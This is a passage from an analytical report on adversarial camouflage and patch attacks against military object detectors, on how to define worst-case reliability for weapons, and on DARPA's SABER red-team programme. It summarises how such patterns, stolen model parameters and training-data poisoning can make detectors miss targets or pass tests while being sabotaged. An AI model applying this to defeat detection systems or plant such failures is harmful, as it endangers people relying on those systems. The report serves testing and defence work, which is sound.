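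These trials are consistent with RAND's finding about distance, because their distances were all within the 100 feet (30 metres) at which RAND's patches still had some effect. Lou and colleagues photographed the model car from 20 to 50 centimetres away, equivalent to 4.8 to 12 metres for a real car. The simulated distances in the two studies ran from 5 to 20 metres. A scale model also leaves out haze, mud and the vibration of a flying camera.

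The results also depend on the detector. On the model car, Lou and colleagues tested only YOLOv3, which dates from 2018. In simulation, their pattern did much less harm to two more capable detectors, lowering DINO's score from 89.9% to 74.2% and GLIP's from 93.9% to 67.5%. But they had computed the pattern on YOLOv3, so one computed on DINO or GLIP could do more damage.

### Fifteen projected images

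Fang and colleagues, two of whom work for the US Army Research Laboratory, report a physical success rate of 100%. They projected pictures onto 3D-printed models, photographed the result and computed a camouflage pattern from the photograph. They projected the edited picture onto the same model and photographed it again. In all 15 cases, Faster R-CNN's confidence stayed below the detection threshold.

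The experiment shows that the computed colours can still work after passing through a projector, a three-dimensional surface and a phone camera, but it avoided most of the difficulties of a battlefield. The room was nearly dark, and the phone stood next to the projector, so it photographed each pattern from the direction the pattern was computed for. Each pattern had to work in only one scene, which makes this a per-image attacker in the terms used earlier, unlike a crew with a paintbrush, which is a committed attacker.

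The high detection thresholds also made it easier for an attack to count as successful. The researchers chose thresholds of 0.948 for aerial scenes and 0.806 for ground-level ones because these gave the best balance of misses and false alarms on ordinary images. In two of the four groups of images, the reported upper limits on the detector's confidence were 0.55 and 0.71. Some of those vehicles might have counted as detected at the 0.50 threshold used in the study of car-roof patches.

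Even in the same dark room, an attack that succeeded on all 15 images could fail on others. If the images were independent random draws, the true success rate could be as low as $0.05^{1/15}$, or 82%, at 95% confidence. For a single group of three images, it could be as low as 37%. The researchers reported a success rate because they considered the set too small for a reliable average precision.

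Their digital tests are more useful for the dispute over ordinary deception because they include vehicles that were only restyled to match their immediate surroundings, with no attack on a detector. In ground-level photographs, this restyling lowered Faster R-CNN's average precision from 85.6% to 67.2%, and adding the attack lowered it to 15.0%. In aerial images, average precision fell from 98.3% to 92.4% with restyling alone and to 18.3% when the attack was added.

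Optimization therefore accounted for most of the effect, whereas in the cargo-marking test by Shrestha and colleagues it added at most 2.6 percentage points. The most likely reason is that Fang and colleagues could recolour the whole vehicle separately in every picture, while Shrestha's group used one printable pattern on part of a roof. Ordinary camouflage also did better in some of Fang's tests. When aerial vehicles looked like a typical object in the scene, such as a tree or a field, the detector ViTDet's score fell from 97.8% to 52.9% without any attack.

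### A person in printed clothes and aircraft beside panels

Yan and colleagues came closer to field conditions by printing their pattern on a long-sleeved shirt and trousers and using a drone to film someone wearing them outdoors, in changing poses and at changing distances. They report that the clothes still worked against five detectors. In simulation, a pattern computed on Faster R-CNN hid people from that detector 93.0% of the time, but from YOLOv8 66.1% of the time and from YOLOv3 only 40.3%.

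The test used one wearer and one outfit, so it cannot establish how well the method works for others, however many frames the video contains. The outdoor success rate also counts every frame in which a detector missed the person, even if it would have missed someone in ordinary clothes too. Filming the same person on the same route in plain green clothes would have provided a baseline.

The researchers optimized the pattern for cameras between 2 and 18 degrees above the horizontal, a range relevant to attack drones. At 18 degrees, a drone 30 metres away is only about 9 metres higher than its target, so the training views represent a low approach rather than overhead surveillance.

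Parked aircraft are the kind of stationary target for which RAND considered large patches feasible. Lian, Mei and colleagues (2022), in *Benchmarking Adversarial Patch Against Aerial Detection*, tested patches against ten aerial detectors. The table shows four of them, with detections on unaltered images set to 100% and full knowledge of each detector:

| Detector | Random pattern on aircraft | Optimized patch on aircraft | Optimized patch beside aircraft |
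|---|---|---|---|
| YOLOv2 | 94.2% | 6.3% | 20.7% |
| Faster R-CNN | 81.4% | 32.9% | 30.3% |
| YOLOv5n | 94.9% | 83.9% | 39.4% |
| Swin Transformer | 89.1% | 73.6% | 57.9% |

These digital results fall far short of the near-total success of RAND's digital patches. Seven of the ten detectors still scored at least 59% with an optimized patch on the aircraft. Several of the newer detectors did worse when the patch lay beside the aircraft. An air force could lay such patches on the tarmac without touching its aircraft, and could make them much larger than any a truck can carry. Lian and colleagues also report that their patches fooled detectors in physical trials, but these trials again used scale models.

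### Short range and few chances

RAND's low estimate of the danger applies to the search mission described earlier, in which the sensors are often far away, people check what the software finds, and the enemy only tries to hide. A printed patch that fools the camera does not affect radar, and surveillance can continue for hours until the patch stops fooling the camera.

A small attack drone may have only one camera and a few seconds to detect its target. At 20 metres per second and 30 frames per second, it would cross the last 100 feet in about 1.5 seconds, or 46 frames. If a pattern hides the vehicle in 99% of frames and errors are independent, the chance that the drone misses it in every frame is $0.99^{46}$, or 63%. At 90% per frame, the chance is below 1%. If the pattern instead works or fails for a whole approach, the chances are 99% and 90%. RAND's reassurance that a correct frame will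 soon follow is much weaker here.

Distance still helps the drone, because in open country it may find the vehicle well before the pattern becomes sharp enough to work, and a tracker could then keep following it. The pattern is a greater threat if the drone clears a line of trees and first sees the vehicle from 80 feet, or if its software has to confirm the target again just before impact. RAND's trial did not test either case.

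Published success rates may also be too high. The RAND team reproduced many attacks from the academic literature but could not reproduce some others, and suspected that the original papers for those had shown only their best examples.

According to DARPA's *SABER*, which outlines a programme for testing battlefield AI, nobody had demonstrated such attacks in operational settings, and the security risks remained largely unknown. The experiments with model cars and a single volunteer filmed by drone do not fill that gap, because none of the detectors belonged to a fielded weapon and no opponent was choosing the view. The lack of a public demonstration is only weak evidence that the attacks would fail, since an army with a pattern that worked against an enemy's missiles would have good reason to keep it secret.

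## Which threat model should define worst-case reliability for a weapon

An army has to decide whether to accept a weapon before a real enemy has tried to fool it. A worst-case reliability figure can support that decision only if it covers the attacks the weapon is likely to face. There are at least five ways to define such a figure, and a classifier can pass under one and fail under another.

### Five ways to define the worst case

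As before, $a$ stands for the attacker's choices about the scene. The function $A(a)$ is the classifier's accuracy given those choices, averaged over the look angles, weather and other conditions the weapon will meet.

| Name | What the figure reports |
|---|---|
| Pixel-limit figure | Robust accuracy when the attacker may change every pixel by up to epsilon |
| Checklist figure | The lowest accuracy in a written list of physical conditions, such as a netted tank in fog |
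| Cost-limited figure | The lowest accuracy over all physical changes that cost at most $B$ per vehicle |
| Red-team figure | The lowest accuracy that a red team achieves with fixed time, money and access |
| Combined figure | The lowest of the other four |

In symbols, the cost-limited figure is

$$A_B=\min_{a:\ \mathrm{cost}(a)\le B}A(a).$$

The attacker here has to choose $a$ before learning the look angle, as a crew with paint does. A red team is a group authorized to play the enemy in order to improve the defender's security, according to the NIST definition cited in DARPA's *Sharpening AI warfighting advantage on the battlefield* (2025).

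A good definition of worst-case reliability should cover the attacks the enemy can carry out and no others. Testers should be able to measure reliability under that definition in a finite number of trials, and a developer should not be able to raise the measured figure without making the weapon more reliable.

| Figure | Includes the enemy's real options | Excludes impossible ones | Measurable in finite tests | Hard to train for |
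|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pixel limit | No | Only if the enemy can edit the pixels | Yes, within bounds | No |
| Checklist | Those its writers foresaw | Yes | Yes, if the list is short | Only if the list stays secret |
| Cost limit | Yes, if the prices are right | Yes | Only as an upper bound | Yes |
| Red team | Those the team found | Yes, if the team works under field conditions | Yes | Yes, if the team varies its methods |
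| Combined | More than any other | No | Only as an upper bound | Partly |

Checklists grow quickly, since six kinds of cover, eight look angles, five kinds of weather and four ranges make 960 combinations. Showing with 95% confidence that a classifier's error rate in one combination is below 5% takes 59 independent trials without an error, because $0.95^{59}$ is just under 0.05. Doing this for every combination would take 56,640 trials. Testers could run most of them in simulation, but the trials with model cars showed that a simulator can rank camouflage patterns in the wrong order.

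Reporting the lowest result also understates a classifier's accuracy if each condition gets few trials. Suppose its true accuracy is 90% in each of 40 conditions, and testers run 20 trials per condition. The chance that at least one condition scores 75% or less is 83%. Testers can correct for this by repeating the lowest-scoring condition with new trials and reporting the second result.

A cost limit covers tricks that nobody has thought to list, which makes it the closest match to an enemy with a budget. But testers can't try every change that $2,000 will buy, and an untried change might do more harm, so their tests give only an upper bound on $A_B$. A red team has the same limitation, and its result also depends on its skill, so a better team would get a lower figure for the same weapon.

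The combined figure is often useless, although it looks like the most cautious choice. It is the lowest of the four results, and ordinary networks score about 0% in the pixel test, so it is about 0% for all of them. A buyer could not use it to choose between a weapon that a wet tarpaulin defeats and one that copes with every camouflage net on the range. By the containment principle, giving the imagined attacker more moves can lower the figure but never raise it, even if no real enemy could make those moves.

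### One classifier with five results

The numbers in this example are invented. An army wants a drone that recognizes tanks, and requires the classifier to label at least 80% of them correctly in the worst case. The classifier labels 94% correctly on ordinary test pictures.

| Figure | Test | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Pixel limit | Changes of up to 8/255, white-box access | 2% |
| Checklist | 12 conditions, the worst being a wet net in fog | 86% |
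| Cost limit | 25 modifications costing up to $2,000 per tank, the worst being cloth skirts that hide the tracks | 71% |
| Red team | Six weeks, $200,000 and no access to the software, ending in a patterned net with skirts at $6,000 per tank | 55% |
| Combined | Lowest of the above | 2% |

Each physical result comes from 400 new trials of the worst case found, with a margin of error of three to five percentage points. The drone therefore passes the checklist but fails the other tests.

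The buyer can reject the drone based on the red team's 55%, because the team achieved it without the software, using things an enemy could buy. The team spent $6,000 per tank, which was over the cost limit, but an enemy would probably pay that much to protect a tank that costs millions of dollars. The buyer should therefore raise the limit to $6,000, which means the cost-limited figure is at most 55%.

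If the red team had instead tried for six weeks and never pushed accuracy below 85%, its result could support accepting the drone, provided the buyer believed that the enemy had no better access and no more skill, time or money than the team. The checklist's 86% cannot support acceptance by itself, because the checklist may omit attacks such as cloth skirts. It is still useful as a cheap test to repeat after every software update, and a low score on a realistic condition would be reason enough to reject the drone.

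The 2% score on the pixel test should only direct further testing. It gives the buyer a reason to check whether an intruder could alter images between the camera and the classifier. If so, the score reflects a real attack, and the buyer could require encryption or a classifier on board the drone. If not, the score should not affect the decision, because a pixel score near zero barely predicts how well a network will perform against paint.

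The cost-limited definition of worst-case reliability is therefore the best one for a weapon, and a red team is the best available way to estimate that reliability. The team uses the definition to determine which attacks count, and its findings show whether the prices and the limit were realistic.

A single figure for tanks still doesn't cover an enemy who wants the drone to strike a civilian bus. The buyer also needs a separate figure for the highest share of civilian vehicles that an attacker can get the classifier to label as tanks. The tolerable share may be far below 20%. Testers would need 2,995 trials without an error to show with 95% confidence that one disguise succeeds less than once in 1,000 attempts.

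### SABER's ground vehicle and drone

DARPA's SABER programme is meant to create a red team for battlefield AI. Its call for proposals, *Securing Artificial Intelligence for Battlefield Effective Robustness (SABER)* (2025), argues that laboratory studies may give a misleading idea of how well attacks work, because most gave the attacker full control of the input and complete access to the model. DARPA treats their results as an upper bound on what attacks can achieve and considers it an open question whether real attacks come close.

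In one of the programme's two exercises, the red team tries to slow an autonomous ground vehicle as it drives to a destination. In the other, it tries to stop a small helicopter-style drone from completing missions such as reconnaissance or a strike. Both exercises measure the effect on the mission rather than on the label, so the double boxes that RAND's patches produced would matter little. One reason for this choice is that technical measures of a module may not track operational performance, according to the Center for a New American Security, a Washington think tank (CNAS, 2025).

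The team may use physical objects, computed attacks on the AI, cyber intrusion and electronic warfare, and may combine them. For example, it could break into a network to steal the model's parameters, use them to compute a pattern, and print it. DARPA suggests glare-resistant printing materials for more durable patches, and emissions that alter sensor readings subtly enough for "perturbation style adversarial attacks". The team may therefore use faint changes, but it has to find a way to deliver them, which the pixel test does not require. The team may not seize control of the steering, because the attack has to work through the AI.

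Another of DARPA's examples is a problem for every definition above. An intruder could tamper with the training data so that the model fails in one particular environment but performs well on test ranges. Trials on those ranges would then produce a high reliability figure for a sabotaged weapon. Testers could catch this only by checking the data or by testing in places the intruder had not anticipated.

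According to DARPA's *Securing Artificial Intelligence for Battlefield Effective Robustness (SABER) Frequently Asked Questions* (2025), the exercises will use white-box, gray-box, black-box and hidden-box levels of access. Gray-box access means partial knowledge of the model, and hidden-box access appears to be DARPA's name for the "no-box" level mentioned earlier.

The call for proposals ruled out handing over passwords or model parameters in advance, so the team may have to gain some of its access on its own. Comparing the four levels of access on one vehicle would show how much secrecy protects a real system. RAND could measure this only with a small network and tiny photographs.

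Several other rules bring the exercises closer to combat. The red team must deal with more than one sensor, and a person supervises the system's decisions. DARPA also plans to vary how conspicuous the attacks are. It sets no limit on computing power but counts how much the team uses. It wants attacks that work on a variety of systems, and it values their effect in the field more than proof that they will always work.

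The two exercises give the attacker different advantages. According to slides by the programme's manager, Nathaniel Bastian (2025), the ground vehicle follows predictable paths, while the drone can approach from any direction. A team that knows the road can place a pattern where the vehicle's cameras will see it at a suitable angle. Even if a pattern works against the ground vehicle, the same kind of pattern may therefore fail against a drone.

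### How DARPA scores an attack

SABER combines the damage, speed and cost of an attack in one measure of the red team's effectiveness:

$$R=\frac{1}{\theta_P P+\theta_T T+\theta_C C}.$$

$P$ is the system's performance under attack divided by its performance without attack. $T$ and $C$ are the time and cost of creating and delivering the attack, each scaled to run from 0 to 1. The weights $\theta$ add up to 1 and reflect how much each quantity matters in the exercise. A good attack has a low $P$, $T$ and $C$, and therefore a high $R$.

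DARPA will fix the scales for time and cost after a first round of trials. As an illustration, take invented weights of 0.6 for performance and 0.2 each for time and cost, and a vehicle that averages 10 metres per second when nobody interferes:

| Attack | Speed (m/s) | P | T | C | R |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 10 | 1.0 | 0 | 0 | 1.67 |
| Mild | 7 | 0.7 | 0.5 | 0.5 | 1.61 |
| Moderate | 6 | 0.6 | 0.5 | 0.5 | 1.79 |
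| Moderate, but quick and cheap | 6 | 0.6 | 0.1 | 0.1 | 2.50 |
| Strong | 3 | 0.3 | 0.5 | 0.5 | 2.63 |

With these weights, a team that slows the vehicle by 30% scores lower than one that does nothing, because doing nothing takes no time or money. During each exercise, DARPA wants $R$ to rise by 10%, 20% and then 40% above the first trial's result. A team that began with the moderate attack could reach the 40% target by working faster and more cheaply, without slowing the vehicle any further.

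That is reasonable for a programme meant to improve red teams. A cheap, quick attack is more dangerous than an expensive one with the same effect, and DARPA says it designed the measure to show such trade-offs. But $R$ does not measure the reliability of the vehicle. A buyer needs to see $P$, $T$ and $C$ separately, because the same $R$ can describe a strong attack that takes months or a weak one that takes an afternoon.

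Bastian's slides also contain a sign problem. They define $P$ as $N/B$, where $B$ is performance without attack and $N$ is performance under attack. For the drone, however, they list $B$ as the mission success rate and $N$ as the mission failure rate. Suppose the drone completes 80% of its missions when nobody interferes. With the same weights as before and $T=C=0.5$, the two readings give opposite rankings:

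| Missions completed under attack | P from success rates | R | P from the slides' drone entry | R |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 60% | 0.75 | 1.54 | 0.50 | 2.00 |
| 20% | 0.25 | 2.86 | 1.00 | 1.25 |

Taken literally, the formula in the slides gives a weaker attack a better score. If the drone completed 10% of its missions under attack, its failure rate would be 0.9 and $P$ would be 0.9/0.8, or 1.13, although $P$ must be between 0 and 1. The call for proposals resolves this by defining $P$ as the ratio of the same performance measure with and without the attack. The failure rate in the slides is probably a labelling mistake.

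The slides also call $1/R$ a proxy for security risk, but it falls as the attack gets stronger. Calculated from success rates, $1/R$ is 0.65 for the weaker attack and 0.35 for the stronger one, which stopped most of the drone's missions. Reading a larger $1/R$ as greater risk would therefore make the drone seem safer under the stronger attack.

A more serious limitation for weapons is that the drone's success rate counts turning back and striking a bus as the same failure. If the strike missions include civilian vehicles, the testers should count wrongful strikes separately.

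### Contracts and schedule

DARPA awarded two SABER contracts on February 1, 2026. An award notice in SAM Daily (2026) lists $3,888,370 for BAE Systems, and the contracts site BidPulsar lists $4,699,075 for Lockheed Martin. HigherGov, another contracts database, reports 51 bids in the competition for the Lockheed contract. Military & Aerospace Electronics' *BAE Systems to help defend military artificial intelligence (AI) from data poisoning* (2026) reported in February that more awards might follow. In May, the software company Kitware (2026), which leads the development of physical attacks with Scientific Systems Company, announced a two-year, $4 million contract. The three contracts total about $12.6 million.

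The plan allows four months for preparation, nine for the ground vehicle, nine for the drone and two for wrapping up. Each exercise includes four trials of about a week each, and the red team uses only existing tools in the first. If the 24 months began with the February contracts, the ground vehicle trials run from June 2026 to February 2027, and the drone trials from March to November 2027. The Lockheed contract ends on January 31, 2028, which fits this schedule.

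DARPA does not appear to have published any exercise results by early December 2026. Participants need a secret clearance, and researchers need DARPA's approval to publish, so the lack of public results is not evidence that the attacks failed. Outsiders may never learn enough to compare the attacks with the published experiments.

### What the US rules require

*DoD Directive 3000.09, Autonomy in Weapon Systems* (2023) comes closest to describing an enemy. It requires enough testing to give confidence that a weapon works as expected against "adaptive adversaries taking realistic and practicable countermeasures". The words "realistic and practicable" favour nets and decoys over pixel changes that nobody could deliver, and "adaptive" is a reason not to rely on a fixed checklist. The directive also calls for AI that can withstand adversarial attacks and spoofing, but this wording does not specify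 what the enemy knows about the software or how much the enemy can spend.

A less prominent clause requires something like a threat model for each weapon. Many autonomous weapons need approval from senior officials before development and again before fielding. A modified version needs new approval if, for example, the expected enemy countermeasures differ substantially from those considered before. Officials can only judge this if someone has recorded which countermeasures the original approval covered. A cost-limited definition would make that record more precise by adding a budget to the list of countermeasures.

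The 2023 directive also weakened an earlier requirement. Paul Scharre pointed out in CNAS (2023) that testing once had to "ensure" that weapons would work as intended and now has to "provide sufficient confidence" that they will. The new wording more accurately describes what finite tests can achieve, but it does not specify how much confidence is sufficient.

The directive's wording may have changed again. According to CSIS's *Defining Autonomy*, a presidential memorandum of June 5, 2026 ordered the Pentagon to update the directive within 90 days and review it every year after that. The deadline was September 3. US Senator Gallego (2026) asked the defence secretary in a June letter how the Pentagon would limit the risks if the update compressed testing and evaluation. NOTUS's *The U.S. Military's AI Policy Is Up For Debate* reported that the existing directive contained no specific testing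 protocols for AI.

The Department of Defense's *DoD Manual 5000.101* (2024), which covers operational and live-fire testing, gives more detailed instructions. Operational tests examine whether a system works in realistic use, and live-fire tests examine how well it survives attack and destroys its targets. Live-fire tests of AI-enabled systems must include attempts to deceive the model, poison its data, query it and extract information. But the manual's procedures do not specify the attacker's goal, knowledge or budget, so a test team could satisfy them with either a small pixel change or a large number of camouflage nets.

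The manual is stronger on preventing developers from training to the test. Testers must keep an independent test set that shares no examples with the training data, and hide it from developers. The set has to include situations unlike those in training and should grow over time. These rules would protect a checklist well. But if testers report which condition caused a failure, developers can train for that condition, so testers need to replace the secret part of the list regularly.

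The manual also recommends basing tests on current methods, such as combinatorial testing, which aims to cover the interactions between settings systematically without running every full combination. For the earlier checklist of 960 combinations, testers could cover every pair of settings with as few as 48 tests, the number of ways to pair six covers with eight look angles, if they can arrange the other settings suitably. They could still miss a failure that needs a certain net, angle and kind of weather together, and an enemy that finds this combination can use it repeatedly.

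Testers must also have access to the training data and the model's technical specifications, which would let them run white-box attacks as a cautious estimate, then repeat the tests with less access. The manual applies to supervised learning, the method used to train the classifiers discussed here, and excludes generative AI and reinforcement learning for now. The Department of Defense's *Developmental Test and Evaluation of Artificial Intelligence-Enabled Systems Guidebook* (2025) provides separate guidance for testing during development.

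A test team could use the categories in NIST's 2025 taxonomy to write a threat model, but the taxonomy doesn't specify which one to use for a particular weapon. In 2023, the National Academies advised the Air Force to prioritise strong cyber defence over other defences. Cyber defence helps most against an intruder who edits pixels and least against a crew using a camouflage net.

These documents require or encourage tests against an enemy without fully defining that enemy. A programme office could write a one-page definition stating which errors the enemy wants to cause, what it knows, what it can spend per vehicle and on research, and whether it can access the data link. The office would have to agree on the definition before testing began, because a developer who had seen the results could argue for whichever definition gave the highest reliability figure.

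### What a failed attack proves

The standard objection to red teams is that they can find failures but can't prove that there are none. If a team fails to fool a classifier, the classifier may be reliable, or the team may have missed something. The objection is correct and applies to every physical test described above. Only a mathematical certificate can prove the absence of failures, and only for changes that someone can define exactly.

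An acceptance decision, however, requires a judgement about whether a particular enemy is likely to find an attack, not proof that none exists. If several independent teams of similar skill have tried and failed, that is some evidence that the enemy would fail too. At 95% confidence, the next such team's chance of success could still be as high as 95% after one failure, or 26% ($1-0.05^{1/10}$) after ten. SABER merges its contractors into one red team, so a failed attempt would be weak evidence about what a different team might achieve.

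Two teams that work separately can also estimate how many failures both have missed. Suppose one team finds 12 ways to fool a classifier, the other finds 10, and 6 appear on both lists. The second team found half of the first team's discoveries. If its 10 are also half of all the ways that exist, the total is about 20. The teams have found 16 between them, so about 4 remain. The true number is probably higher, because both teams tend to find the easy failures. If their lists hardly overlapped, the buyer would know that the search was far from complete.

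Red teams may also test too little of the system. In *Red Teaming AI Red Teaming*, Majumdar, Pendleton and Gupta (2025) argue that red teaming of generative AI has narrowed from a broad exercise in critical thinking to a search for flaws in individual models. An army could make the same mistake by testing a classifier apart from its sensors, data links and operators. Bastian makes a similar complaint about military AI in SIGNAL Media's *DOD Agency Propelling the Evolution of AI Red Teaming*. SABER addresses the problem by letting the red team attack the whole chain from the environment to the model's output.

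The wider search makes the result harder to interpret. If the red team steals a password and corrupts the model, the drone's failure is real but isn't evidence about camouflage. The team should report a separate figure for each attack route and level of access. In the invented example, the buyer could respond to the 55% by retraining on patterned nets, but would need better network security to deal with a corrupted model.

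### When attacks become cheaper

The weakness of a cost limit is that prices change. A pattern that needs a team of engineers this year may need only a laptop in a few years. SABER itself could contribute, since Bastian's slides describe a future tool that automatically recommends effective attacks. An enemy that built a similar tool would also lower its research costs.

Suppose the cost of a given attack halves every three years. The red team's modification, which costs $6,000 per tank, would then fall within the original $2,000 limit in less than five years. If the army expected to keep the drone for 12 years, the cost would halve four times in that period. To cover an enemy that can spend $2,000 per tank in the drone's last year, the army would need to test attacks that cost $32,000 per tank today.

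This probably overstates the problem for ordinary deception. Computation may become much cheaper, but the prices of cloth, poles and the crew's time will not fall as fast. Testers should therefore set separate spending limits for research and for equipping each vehicle. The research limit should allow for cheaper computing and for a large army spreading the expense over thousands of vehicles. The limit per vehicle can stay closer to present prices, but it should be based on the enemy's wages, not the tester's.

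Current prices are also uncertain. According to DARPA's award notice for BAE Systems, little or no historical data existed for estimating how much work the research would take, so the agency agreed to reimburse costs instead of fixing a price. The first SABER trials could provide some of the missing data, since the team has to record the time and cost of every attack.

A buyer can rely less on any one price by asking for accuracy at several budgets. In the invented example, accuracy would be 94% with no attack, at most 71% at $2,000 per tank and at most 55% at $6,000. When an attack becomes cheaper, the army can move it to a lower budget without repeating the trials. New kinds of attack still require new trials, and under the Pentagon's manual programmes are already expected to re-evaluate their measures as the threat changes.
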